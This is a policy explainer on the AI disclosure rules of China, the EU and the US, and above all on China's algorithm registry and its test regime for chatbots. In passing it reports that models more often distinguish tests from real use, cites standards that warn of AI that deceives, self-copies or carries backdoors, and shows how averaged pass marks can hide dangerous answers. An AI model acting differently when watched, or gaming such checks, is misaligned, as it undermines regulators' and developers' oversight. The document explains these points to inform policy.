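# What China, the European Union and the United States require AI developers to disclose, and to whom

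## What disclosure rules ask for and how to judge them

AI disclosure rules require or invite companies that build AI models to give information about those models to people outside the development team. A disclosure can be a form, a set of test results, a published report or access to the model itself. China, the European Union and the United States all have such rules, some binding and some voluntary, but the disclosures they cover differ noticeably.

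Before launching a very capable chatbot in China, a company files a set of documents with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). One of them is a list of the keywords that the chatbot blocks, according to the compliance-advice site Tech Jacks Solutions. To launch the same chatbot in the EU, the company sends a report on the model's most serious risks to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. In California, it publishes a summary of its risk assessment. The state's emergency services office gets more than the public does, including ongoing summaries of the company's internal work on catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' guide to the statute, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

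Disclosures could also go to a security agency, an outside auditor, a firm that builds products on the model, or the developer's own board. Each would use the same fact differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their pre-release tests, that a new model would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and that they released the models with extra safeguards. A security agency that learns this can test the safeguards by attacking them itself. A firm that resells the model can add its own filter, and a board can hold back the launch. An ordinary newspaper reader can do very little, except perhaps write to a legislator, while someone who wants such a weapon learns which model to try.

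### Three uses of a disclosure

The text of a rule alone does not show what recipients will do with the documents. Three uses matter here. Safety oversight is the use of a disclosure by someone who can detect, prevent or limit serious harm from a model. State control is its use to decide what a model may say, or who may have it, for the government's own political or strategic ends. Market legitimacy is its use to show customers, investors or officials that a product is acceptable, whether or not it is safe.

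One document can serve all three purposes. An official might read a test report and order the developer to fix a model that explains how to make nerve gas. Another official might use the same report to confirm that the model refuses questions about the ruling party. The developer might then cite the official approval in a sales pitch.

A document's title reveals little about its purpose. In the introduction to an English translation of China's 2024 draft standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, judge that the draft deals mainly with content the Communist Party objects to. They list pornography and defamation as well as criticism of the Party's hold on power, so even the political part of the standard is not purely political. China's algorithm registration system also has several purposes.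 In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found that it controls entry to the market, helps officials find illegal practices and serves as industrial policy, since the city of Shenzhen pays companies up to one million yuan for each algorithm they register.

Western disclosures also have mixed uses. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that the public may mistake pre-release tests for assurances of safety. They also list lower exposure to lawsuits, a respectable but commercial reason to cooperate, among the benefits that companies can expect from disclosing and submitting to checks.

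We therefore have to judge disclosure rules by evidence of how regulators use them. A regulator that reads a report and delays a launch until the developer repairs a dangerous fault is exercising safety oversight, but one that sends a model back because it discussed a banned political subject is exercising state control, whatever the form is called. Where there is no evidence of use either way, outsiders don't know which purpose the rules serve.

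### Five questions to put to each disclosure

Evidence of use is often thin, because many of the documents are confidential. Five questions at least narrow down what a disclosure could achieve:

1. Does it concern severe harm?
2. Does it arrive before the decision it should inform?
3. Can anyone check it?
4. Can the recipient act on it?
5. Can outsiders see what the recipient does with it?

A disclosure does little for safety oversight if it covers trivial matters, comes too late, or nobody can check it or act on it. Secrecy about what the recipient does with disclosures is a different kind of defect. A regulator might do excellent work in secret, but nobody else could distinguish it from one that files the reports and ignores them.

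Most of what researchers know about disclosure rules comes from outside AI. The standard source, *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), studies eighteen disclosure policies, from company accounts to nutrition labels. It describes how such a policy works as a cycle. The law makes a company reveal a fact. People take the fact in and change what they buy, where they invest or what they protest about. The company notices the change and alters its practices. People will respond only if they find the information valuable and understandable, and have it when and where they make their choice. The company will respond only if it can detect their reaction and cares about it.

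A disclosure rule can change people's behaviour and still miss its goal. Fung and his co-authors imagine shoppers who read new nutrition labels and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which does nothing to reduce heart disease. Of the eight American policies they examined most closely, they rated three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective.

Their best example was restaurant hygiene grades. In most American communities, health inspection results stay in government files. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post a letter grade from their latest inspection where customers can see it from the street. The scheme does well on all five questions. Food poisoning can put people in hospital, and diners see the grade while they are still deciding where to eat. A public inspector does the checking, diners can choose another restaurant,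 and researchers can measure whether they do. Jin and Leslie, the economists who first evaluated the grades, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent.

The hospital finding did not hold up when tested against more data. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to twenty-six. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so admissions were already falling. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, it detected nearly the same "effect" there. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, which may well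 stand. Still, restaurant grading was the leading example of a disclosure rule making people safer, and it scored well on the five questions. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a disclosure works, though a poor one can show that it is unlikely to.

They are more useful for identifying failures, and *Full Disclosure* describes many. American law requires large employers to give sixty days' notice of a plant closure, but by then the company has long since decided, and workers and unions have almost no chance of changing the decision. Factories must report how many pounds of each toxic chemical they release, but pounds don't measure how poisonous the chemical is or how many people breathe it in. When the book appeared, no agency systematically audited the figures, and some companies had achieved "paper reductions" by changing how they estimated releases. Employers must post data sheets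 on hazardous substances at work, but workers in one study understood only about 60 percent of the contents. Even a worker who understands all of it may be unable to change jobs or persuade the boss to buy a different solvent.

By contrast, few borrowers look at the mortgage lending data that banks must disclose, but community groups and federal regulators do. Banks listen to them when a merger is pending, because regulators then review the banks' record of lending to local communities. Their leverage made these few readers more effective than a large number of readers without it.

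That matters for AI, where the consumer-choice half of the theory applies poorly. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the book's closing chapter, recommends disclosure only where it is tolerable for some people to end up better protected than others. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it because labels would have left children in some districts breathing more lead. Catastrophic risk from AI looks more like lead than like a dirty kitchen. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of society-wide effects once companies have deployed these systems widely. For severe harm, the most important reader is therefore usually someone with the power to stop or change something, and whether the general public finds the document easy to read matters less.

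AI disclosures are also harder to check than a kitchen. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps in rules on disclosing training data: the facts a rule requires may not serve its purpose, the rule may not be enforced, and the published facts may not change what companies do. The paper gives nutrition labels, which AI policymakers often cite as a model, as a cautionary example. In 1994 US officials sampled foods at random and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the responsible agencies later gave up random sampling. Those agencies employ many food scientists, while few governments have as many AI specialists. Bengio and colleagues also report a problem that food doesn't have, which is that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A developer can therefore report its test results honestly and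 still be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

### Reasons for keeping information back

Developers and some officials have serious arguments against disclosure, the most familiar being that it would expose trade secrets. Training data and methods are worth money to rivals. Shen and colleagues, who want more substantive data rules, accept that letting outsiders query a training set is costly and could expose how a company builds its models. The argument is weaker for safety test results, because a competitor who learns that a model failed a test learns little about how to build it.

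Security is a stronger reason for withholding information. A precise account of a weakness helps anyone who wants to exploit it, and the damage can spread because a trick that defeats the safeguards of one company's model often works on other companies' models. Bommasani and colleagues think some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor. They still generally prefer publication, arguing that journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to spot harm, while governments are short of staff. Publication can be compatible with security, because the danger lies mostly in the working details of an attack, which a developer can usually withhold while admitting that the problem exists.

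Disclosure also costs companies and governments money. The toxic-release rules forced many factories to build measuring systems they had never had, though seeing the totals for the first time led some managers to cut pollution. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, which Ho and colleagues estimate increased its food safety programme's budget by roughly 19 percent. A fixed reporting cost is hardest on small companies, which is one reason for lawmakers to limit the heaviest duties to the largest developers.

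Another worry is that paperwork will replace safety work. People who must report a number tend to focus on improving the number rather than what it measures. Fung and colleagues cite doctors who avoid the sickest patients when the state publishes death rates, and schools that teach to the test. After US law added sesame to the allergens that food labels must declare, more products listed it, since companies run little risk of a penalty for over-reporting. Similarly, an AI developer could write a long report that lists every conceivable risk without identifying the ones that worried its engineers.

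The most interesting argument for confidentiality is that people report more candidly when their reports aren't published. Around 2000 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed at least 44,000 Americans a year, and it urged Congress and the states to make hospitals publish the serious ones. Doctors replied that publication would lead physicians to hide mistakes for fear of lawsuits, and that hospitals would learn more from confidential reports. Their coalition defeated the federal bill, which died in committee. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* treats this as a triumph of lobbying, which it probably was, but the argument doesn't depend on who made it. Shen and her co-authors find the same incentive in AI. A company that fully describes its training data may invite copyright or privacy suits, and may reasonably conclude that breaking the disclosure rule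 is cheaper than obeying it.

Confidential reporting to a regulator partly addresses that fear, but it keeps the information from the public. Six years after the Institute's appeal, nearly all the information on deaths from medical error was still in hospital files, if hospitals had collected it at all. In a worse case, tobacco companies paid for campaigns to make the public doubt that smoking was harmful, even though their own research had confirmed it, and it took decades of litigation to bring the documents out. A regulator with the power to demand such research might have acted on it sooner, or might have done nothing with it. When reports are confidential, it is therefore more important for outsiders to see some of what the regulator does.

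### Timeline, 2022 to December 2026

China moved first. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect more than three years before the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks.

- March 1, 2022: China's Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation
- January 10, 2023: China's deep synthesis provisions
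- July 2023: first White House voluntary commitments
- August 15, 2023: China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services
- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul
- September 2024: veto of California's SB 1047
- April 2025: China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025
- June 17, 2025: *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*
- July 2025: EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI
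- August 2, 2025: start of the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models
- September 1, 2025: China's labelling measures for AI-generated content
- January 1, 2026: California's SB 53 and AB 2013
- June 2, 2026: US executive order on early access to frontier models
- August 2026: start of EU fines for general-purpose AI providers
- September 29, 2026: White House Accord on Super Intelligence
- December 3, 2026: White House deadlines for outside auditors

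## China's public registry of algorithms

Since March 1, 2022, companies that run certain kinds of algorithms on the Chinese internet have had to file information about them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC publishes part of each filing in an online registry that anyone can search, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

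The rules behind the registry, the Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation, predate ChatGPT. They mostly cover software that chooses what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops, though they also apply to algorithms that generate content or dispatch workers. The CAC issued them with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, so the requirements are varied. Platforms must promote "mainstream value orientations", avoid leading children into online addiction, protect delivery workers' pay and rest, and not use customers' habits to set unfair prices (Toner, Creemers and Webster 2022, *Translation*).

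### What Article 24 requires

Article 24 requires only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to file, and the provisions don't define either phrase. Lawyers borrow a definition from the CAC's 2018 rules on security assessments, which Creemers (2018) translated into English in *Translation*. Those rules cover forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, livestreams and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could incite people "to engage in specific activities".

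That second category could include almost anything, and lawyers advise clients to assume that it does. Xie and Zhao (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a service may qualify if it is open to unspecified users or lets people post comments or messages. Wang and Yang go further in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide for companies from the firm Guantao, and say that any information service offered to the public may qualify. Either way, the test is how many people a service can reach or mobilize, so a harmless video app has to file, while a company that uses a dangerous model only internally does not.

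A company that meets the test must submit six things:

- its name
- the form of the service
- the field in which it uses the algorithm
- the type of algorithm, such as search or personalised recommendation
- a self-assessment report
- the text that it proposes to publish

The article also mentions "other such information", which lets the CAC ask for more. The first four items are little more than labels. The company judges the safety of its own algorithm in the self-assessment and drafts its own public entry in the proposed text.

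The article sets the filing deadline at ten working days after the service starts, which is too late to inform the decision to launch. A company has ten working days to report any change in the filed information, and twenty to cancel the filing if it closes the service. Article 25 gives officials thirty working days to accept a complete filing or reject an incomplete one, but does not require them to assess the algorithm's quality. Xie and Zhao found that the process usually took two to three months in practice, because officials often asked companies for missing material.

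The penalties are small. Officials start with a warning and an order to correct the fault. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). Wang and Yang report that one district of Guangzhou pays companies up to 200,000 yuan for completing a filing, which is twice the maximum fine for failing to file.

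### The deep synthesis rules and Baidu's two entries

In January 2023 a second set of rules extended the registry to "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or edits text, speech, images, video or virtual scenes. The term covers face-swapping apps, voice clones and programs that answer questions, so it includes most of what people now call generative AI. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022, English text in AGORA) extend the filing requirement beyond companies that offer a service to users to include those that supply the underlying technology to others, which the rules call "technical supporters". They also add a requirement that app stores check whether the services they carry have filed.

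Much of the pressure to register comes from app stores. At the end of July 2023 Apple removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services in China. In a notice reproduced by Xie and Zhao, it told developers to make sure they complied with the deep synthesis rules. Wang and Yang report that the Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi stores, among others, now refuse any generative AI app that hasn't completed its filing. The ten days allowed for filing after launch therefore matter very little for a phone app, because the company can't reach most of its customers until it has a filing number.

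The split between providers and technical supporters also explains why one model can have two entries. The search company Baidu filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter for the products it sells to other businesses. The example comes from *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise. Because each entry describes a model in a particular role, the number of entries isn't the number of models.

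Generative entries soon outnumbered the others. The CAC's first deep synthesis list, in June 2023, had 41 algorithms. By August 2024, Wang and Yang counted 1,919, compared with 448 on the older list for recommendation algorithms. Many chatbots must also complete a separate and much stricter filing.

### What the public sees and what only the CAC sees

The Guangzhou government's guide for local firms, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main documents in a company's file: a signed undertaking, an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment report and the text for publication. Only the last is meant for the public, and it explains the algorithm's basic principle, how it operates, where the company uses it and for what purpose.

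The video platform Youku reproduces these fields on its own website, in *优酷算法推荐服务公示*. Its entry for the algorithm behind its search box reads as follows, in summary:

| Field | What Youku discloses |
|---|---|
| Name | Youku information retrieval algorithm |
| Type | Search and filtering |
| Filing number | 110108381509704220013 |
| Basic principle | Takes the words a user types and predicts which videos or services will interest that user |
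| Operating mechanism | Finds candidates by matching text and by comparing numerical representations from a neural network. Draws on the search terms, features of the videos and the user's activity on Youku. A relevance model keeps results close to the search, and a further step adds variety |
| Where used | Youku's search box and similar searches |
| Purpose | Helps users find the video they want quickly |

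Users learn from this description mainly that their past activity on Youku affects the search results. Much of it would fit any large video site, and Youku doesn't disclose how much weight it gives past activity, what data it used to train the neural network, or which videos it keeps out of the results.

Youku's entry is fairly detailed by the registry's standards. The social network Weibo described its list of trending searches as the sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du remark in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022) that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this. They argue that the CAC would have learned nothing useful about how the algorithms work if it had received only the public entries.

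The regulator receives more information than the public registry shows. Sheehan and Du studied screenshots of the filing forms in a user manual for companies, which they found on the registry's website. Companies must name every open-source and self-built dataset they used to train the algorithm and give the source of each. They must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload their self-assessment as a PDF. Two further sections are titled "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual doesn't show those pages.

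Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry does not give the government direct access to companies' algorithms or code, although some observers had assumed it did. But Article 28 lets officials assess an algorithm's security themselves and requires the company to provide technical support and data. Article 29 requires officials to keep confidential any trade secrets they learn.

The published text has little detail, partly because companies decide what goes into it. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (Liu, 2025), a critique in a Chinese social science journal, points out that the provisions don't list exactly what a company must make public. Companies regard their algorithms as trade secrets, so most publish as little as they can. Liu proposes listing the information that companies may keep secret and requiring more disclosure for riskier algorithms.

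### What researchers have learned from the entries

Together, the registry's thousands of entries give a useful picture of the industry. In *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, the research firm Trivium China combined the deep synthesis lists with the CAC's separate list of generative AI services and counted 3,739 entries as of April 2025. About 22 percent belonged to organisations with ties to the state, and only 0.5 percent to foreign companies. Trivium also used the division between consumer services and business tools as a rough guide to which companies were building their own technology. About 2,000 companies had a public-facing generative product, but only about 650 had a tool that other businesses could build on.

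By November 2025 there were more than 6,000 records. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian used them to argue against the common view that China is in a centrally directed race with the United States. Private companies file most of the models, and even the leading developers mostly build for particular commercial uses. Qian also warns against using the totals to measure innovation, since some companies may be filing in response to local subsidies. Trivium's figures, which show 66 entries for Alibaba and its affiliates and three for DeepSeek, suggest the same caution.

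The entries provide information about the market but don't show how any model behaves. Qian also identifies large gaps in their coverage of the market. The registry excludes companies' internal systems, military research and services offered only abroad. Most new versions of a model also lack their own entries. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, have none, although Chinese companies rushed to adopt R1 after its release in January 2025.

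Developers have ten days to report changes, yet Qian says that only a few refiled their deep synthesis filings, which were supposed to track updates. Perhaps the others ignored the rule. They may also have had nothing to correct, because a description as general as Weibo's can stay accurate even if the company replaces the entire system it describes. Either way, the public registry doesn't show what changed between versions, which someone worried about dangerous capabilities would want to know.

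### Is the filing a formality?

Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process, and compared their accounts with official documents and legal commentary. According to many of these sources, the original registration was easy and "largely a formality", at least compared with the stricter procedure for chatbots. Liu's reading of the law supports this, since officials review the form of a filing rather than its substance. Chinese scholars disagree about whether to call registration a licence, an official confirmation, a notification or a record.

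Xie and Zhao, by contrast, describe the two main documents, one on the company's security responsibilities and one on the algorithm itself, as fairly substantive, with details of staffing, internal rules and safeguards. Both accounts can be true, since a document may take weeks to write and still get only a quick check for completeness. Writing the documents might even do some good, as toxic-release reporting did in some American factories, by making a company examine its own algorithm. But Xie and Zhao give no example of a company that changed an algorithm as a result.

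A filing number still has commercial value. Wang and Yang tell clients that an entry earns users' trust and helps a product get ahead of competitors. Xie and Zhao expected customers in finance, telecoms and healthcare to start demanding a filing number from their suppliers. But the number is a rather weak reason for users or customers to trust a company, because it mainly shows that the company's paperwork was complete.

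### Learning about the industry or watching public opinion

Sheehan and Du see the registry mainly as a way for the government to learn. Before it existed, they write, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". They cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simple language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Even a crude list of which companies run which algorithms shows such officials where to ask for more information. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet, which looked clumsy until the government understood the industry well enough to tighten them. Their account fits what happened in 2023, when the CAC introduced its stricter procedure for chatbots but kept the old registration, which companies typically complete first.

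The other reading is that the registry maps the channels through which people in China can be influenced or organised. The wording of Article 24 is good evidence for this, because it shares the phrase "public opinion properties" with the 2018 rules. Those rules require services with such properties to assess how well they verify users' identities, log their activity and help the police and security agencies. The services must also assess "the risk of losing control over social mobilization". In the foreword to the translation, Creemers concludes that the government's idea of cybersecurity includes preventing unrest that starts online. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media policy, similarly interprets the 2018 rules as a sign that the government wants to prepare for shocks from new technology and neutralise them.

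Some companies have filing numbers for the algorithms they use to police their users. Aliyun Drive, Alibaba's cloud storage service, describes one in its algorithm service statement, *阿里云盘算法服务说明*. The algorithm scans files that people upload or share, as well as those they only store, for pornography, gambling, terrorism, fraud and "feudal superstition", among other things.

The two readings are compatible, since a government has to understand a channel before it can control it. The public opinion reading better explains which companies have to file. It doesn't fully explain what they have to file, since a censor has no obvious need to know the source of every training dataset. The concern in the provisions for delivery workers and overcharged customers also seems genuine.

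On either reading, the registry plays little part in preventing catastrophic harm. Any contribution would have to come from the self-assessment reports, which outsiders can't read. Sheehan and Du thought the reports might deal mainly with controlling public expression, but might also cover the misuse of generative models and deliberate attacks on them. They couldn't tell whether the reports were thorough or cursory.

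## China's filing system for generative AI services

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company usually has to enter its algorithm in the algorithm registry and submit its model for a separate review. In that review, officials put questions to the model and can delay its launch until the answers satisfy them. Chinese lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise between April and June 2024 called the two procedures a "dual registration system".

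The filing system has only a thin basis in law. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids incitement to subversion or separatism, and covers discrimination, unfair business practices and other people's rights. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", the same test the registry uses. For the filing, the article refers to the registry's rules. The tougher procedure developed in practice, and one of Bit Wise's lawyers thought formal law-making might follow.

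### From application to filing number

The details kept changing while Bit Wise was asking about them, and some of the sources contradicted each other. In outline, a filing goes like this:

1. The company registers its algorithm in the older registry. If the product is open to the public, the authorities then ask for the full filing (*bei'an*), though some sources say that companies start this step themselves.
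2. The company applies through the CAC office in its province and hands over its documents, including five attachments.
3. It creates test accounts so that officials can question the model before the public can. Some lawyers said that the CAC had passed this work to outside agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which.
4. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company trains the model further and officials test it again. This can take several rounds.
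5. The central CAC accepts the filing and the service gets a filing number. The provincial office announces it, and the central CAC adds it to a national list.

The first attachment is the company's security self-assessment, and the second is the user agreement. The third contains the rules for annotators, the workers who label examples for training the model. The other two are the service's list of blocked keywords and the questions the company used to test the service. Together they show officials what limits the company set and how it checked them, which is far more than the registry's public entries reveal about any algorithm.

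Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether the provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the papers to Beijing, and practice may differ between provinces. No official document describes what the testers ask. All of Bit Wise's sources expected the main concern to be whether the content is legal and politically acceptable. The CAC apparently stays in contact with the company after launch, much as it does with social media platforms.

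### Apps that use someone else's model

Many companies build an app on a model that another company has already filed. They only have to complete a lighter registration (*dengji*) with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. This rule appears in the regulator's latest notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Once an app is online, it must show users which model it runs on and give either the model's filing number or the app's own registration number.

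As with the older registry, much of the pressure to obtain that number comes from app stores. In November 2026, Apple made filing information a standard part of submitting new apps for mainland China that have features such as a chatbot, image generation or voice editing, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). A developer that uses another company's technology may also have to upload the agreement permitting it. Apple checks these documents but does not check the models. Developers of existing apps have until January 31, 2027, to comply.

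The system now also covers new kinds of product. The 133 services that completed a filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on the user's phone and one "human-like" interactive service. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the CAC and four other agencies issued measures in 2026 specifically for human-like services, which simulate human personality and emotion. Content tests alone would be a poor way to judge these services, because a companion app can harm a lonely teenager by encouraging dependence without producing any banned content.

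### The technical standard

The Interim Measures don't explain how to carry out a security assessment, so companies turned to TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), known as TC260-003. TC260 is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, and the CAC oversees it. When the document came out in February 2024, it was the only detailed official guide to the assessment. It has no legal force of its own, but Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary on its release, places it among the texts that companies follow because regulators back them.

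TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the country's image, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy |
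| Unfitness for sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine, counselling or critical infrastructure |

Most of these would be familiar to regulators anywhere. CSET says the same of the concerns about bias, personal data and copyright, and identifies the guidelines on Chinese politics and history as specific to a censored internet. The blocked-keyword list gives the groups unequal weight. It must contain at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three groups have no minimum. The company should update the list every week.

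The company first checks its training data. It samples each source, such as a website, before collecting material from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal or unhealthy". It samples again after collection. Staff then read at least 4,000 random items from the finished training data, of which 96 percent must be free of all 31 risks. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 percent must pass.

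To test the model itself, the company writes three sets of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The company draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of the risks. It does this three times, checking the answers once with people, once with keywords and once with a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories). A second set has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300.

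The third set also has at least 500 questions, all of which the model should answer. When tested on 300 of them, it may refuse no more than 5 percent. The set must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about China rather than refuse every question that mentions the country.

### A worked example

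Suppose a company puts its chatbot through the checks, and it passes all the automated ones. The pass marks below come from TC260-003, but the results are invented.

| Check | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 items of training data, read by staff | At least 3,840 clean | 3,872 | 3,872 | 3,872 |
| Answers to 1,000 test questions, read by staff | At least 900 clean | 924 | 951 | 946 |
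| 300 questions to refuse | At least 285 refusals | 279 | 293 | 288 |
| 300 questions to answer | At most 15 refusals | 8 | 21 | 13 |
| Result | | Fail | Fail | Pass |

On the first attempt, the model refuses 93 percent of the forbidden questions, six refusals short of passing. The company then trains it to be more cautious. The second version refuses enough of the forbidden questions, but it also refuses 7 percent of the harmless ones, which is too many. The third version passes on both counts.

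Because the pass marks are averages, a model can pass while failing completely on one subject. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 main test questions concern terrorism, which is the minimum. A random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. If the model gives a dangerous answer to all 25 and answers everything else safely, it still scores 97.5 percent. An average is a sensible measure of minor faults, such as occasional rudeness, but a bad one for rare and very severe harms, where a single useful answer to the wrong person may be too many.

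The company also carries out the safety assessment itself, or pays an outside agency to do so. Three people sign the report: the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal part. A failed check doesn't automatically end the application, since the company can report that it meets the requirements "partially" and explain what it plans to do. So the officials' test accounts matter more than the assessment scores, because testing through those accounts is the only step at which someone other than the company or its contractor puts questions to the model.

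### The clause on long-term risks

TC260-003, issued in early 2024, does mention catastrophic harm. Its fourth chapter tells companies to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about systems that might deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. It also tells them to focus on the risk that AI could be used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

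But companies don't have to file anything under this clause. It is in chapter four, while the assessment report covers only chapters five to eight, and it doesn't specify a test, threshold or document. The list of 31 risks doesn't name weapons or malware either. A company could include questions about nerve agents under terrorism or harm to health, and an official with a test account could ask them too, but the standard doesn't require either of them to do so.

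On November 1, 2025, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 replaced TC260-003 as the main reference for filings. Its main text has no equivalent of the clause on long-term risks, as CSET's full translation shows. Perhaps the drafters thought that such risks belonged in TC260's separate guidance on AI safety. The omission changed little for companies, because the clause had never required them to disclose anything.

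Much of the rest did not change, including the 31 risks, the 5 percent limit on "illegal and unhealthy" material in a data source and the 90 percent pass mark for answers. The sizes of the keyword list and question sets and the two refusal rates moved to an appendix "for reference". The test questions must now cover every language and format the service offers, so a company can no longer test only the Chinese text version of a chatbot that also works in English and generates images. Companies must also regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Where a model runs on the user's device, the device must filter the model's output with a keyword list, keep safety logs and download updates.

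Two industrial rules are also gone. TC260-003 had required companies to assess the supply chain for their chips and had barred them from building a public service on another firm's model unless that model had a filing. Geopolitechs predicted that the second rule, if enforced, would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then using Meta's Llama 2. Dropping that rule may change little in practice, because an app still qualifies for the lighter registration only if the model it calls has a filing.

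The new standard is formally voluntary. CSET doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which are among the firms being tested, helped draft the standard alongside a police research institute and the national cyber emergency centre. The companies' involvement probably made the tests more workable.

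### Registration or licence?

Bit Wise points out that two scholars of Chinese AI policy have described this system in nearly opposite terms. Angela Huyue Zhang, citing lawyers, wrote that many AI firms only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan thought that regulators had turned registration into something more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

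The disagreement matters because a licensing system lets the government decide what reaches the market, while a register only informs it of what is there. The government could one day use that licensing power to block a model that helps people make weapons.

The wording of the law supports Zhang, since Article 17 sets no deadline and doesn't mention approval, and the registry rules it refers to allow companies to file after launch. In practice, the process is closer to Sheehan's description, at least for a public chatbot with its own model. Officials get access before release and can demand changes, and the service stays offline in the meantime. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) also describes the Measures as requiring government approval before release. Zhang's description better fits the lighter registration process, which now covers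 almost half of the services the CAC lists.

The CAC publishes only successful applications, so no one outside it knows how many don't succeed at first. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for a long time. In May 2024 the news outlet 36kr counted 305 Chinese models, about 45 percent of which had a filing. The rest were not necessarily rejected, since 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to offer them to the public.

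The numbers have since grown quickly:

| Date | Filed services | Registered apps |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, the second from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the third from the Cyberspace Administration of China. In the first ten months of 2026, the number of registered apps grew by 520 and the number of filed services by 497, the first time in these figures that registration, the lighter route, grew by more than filing.

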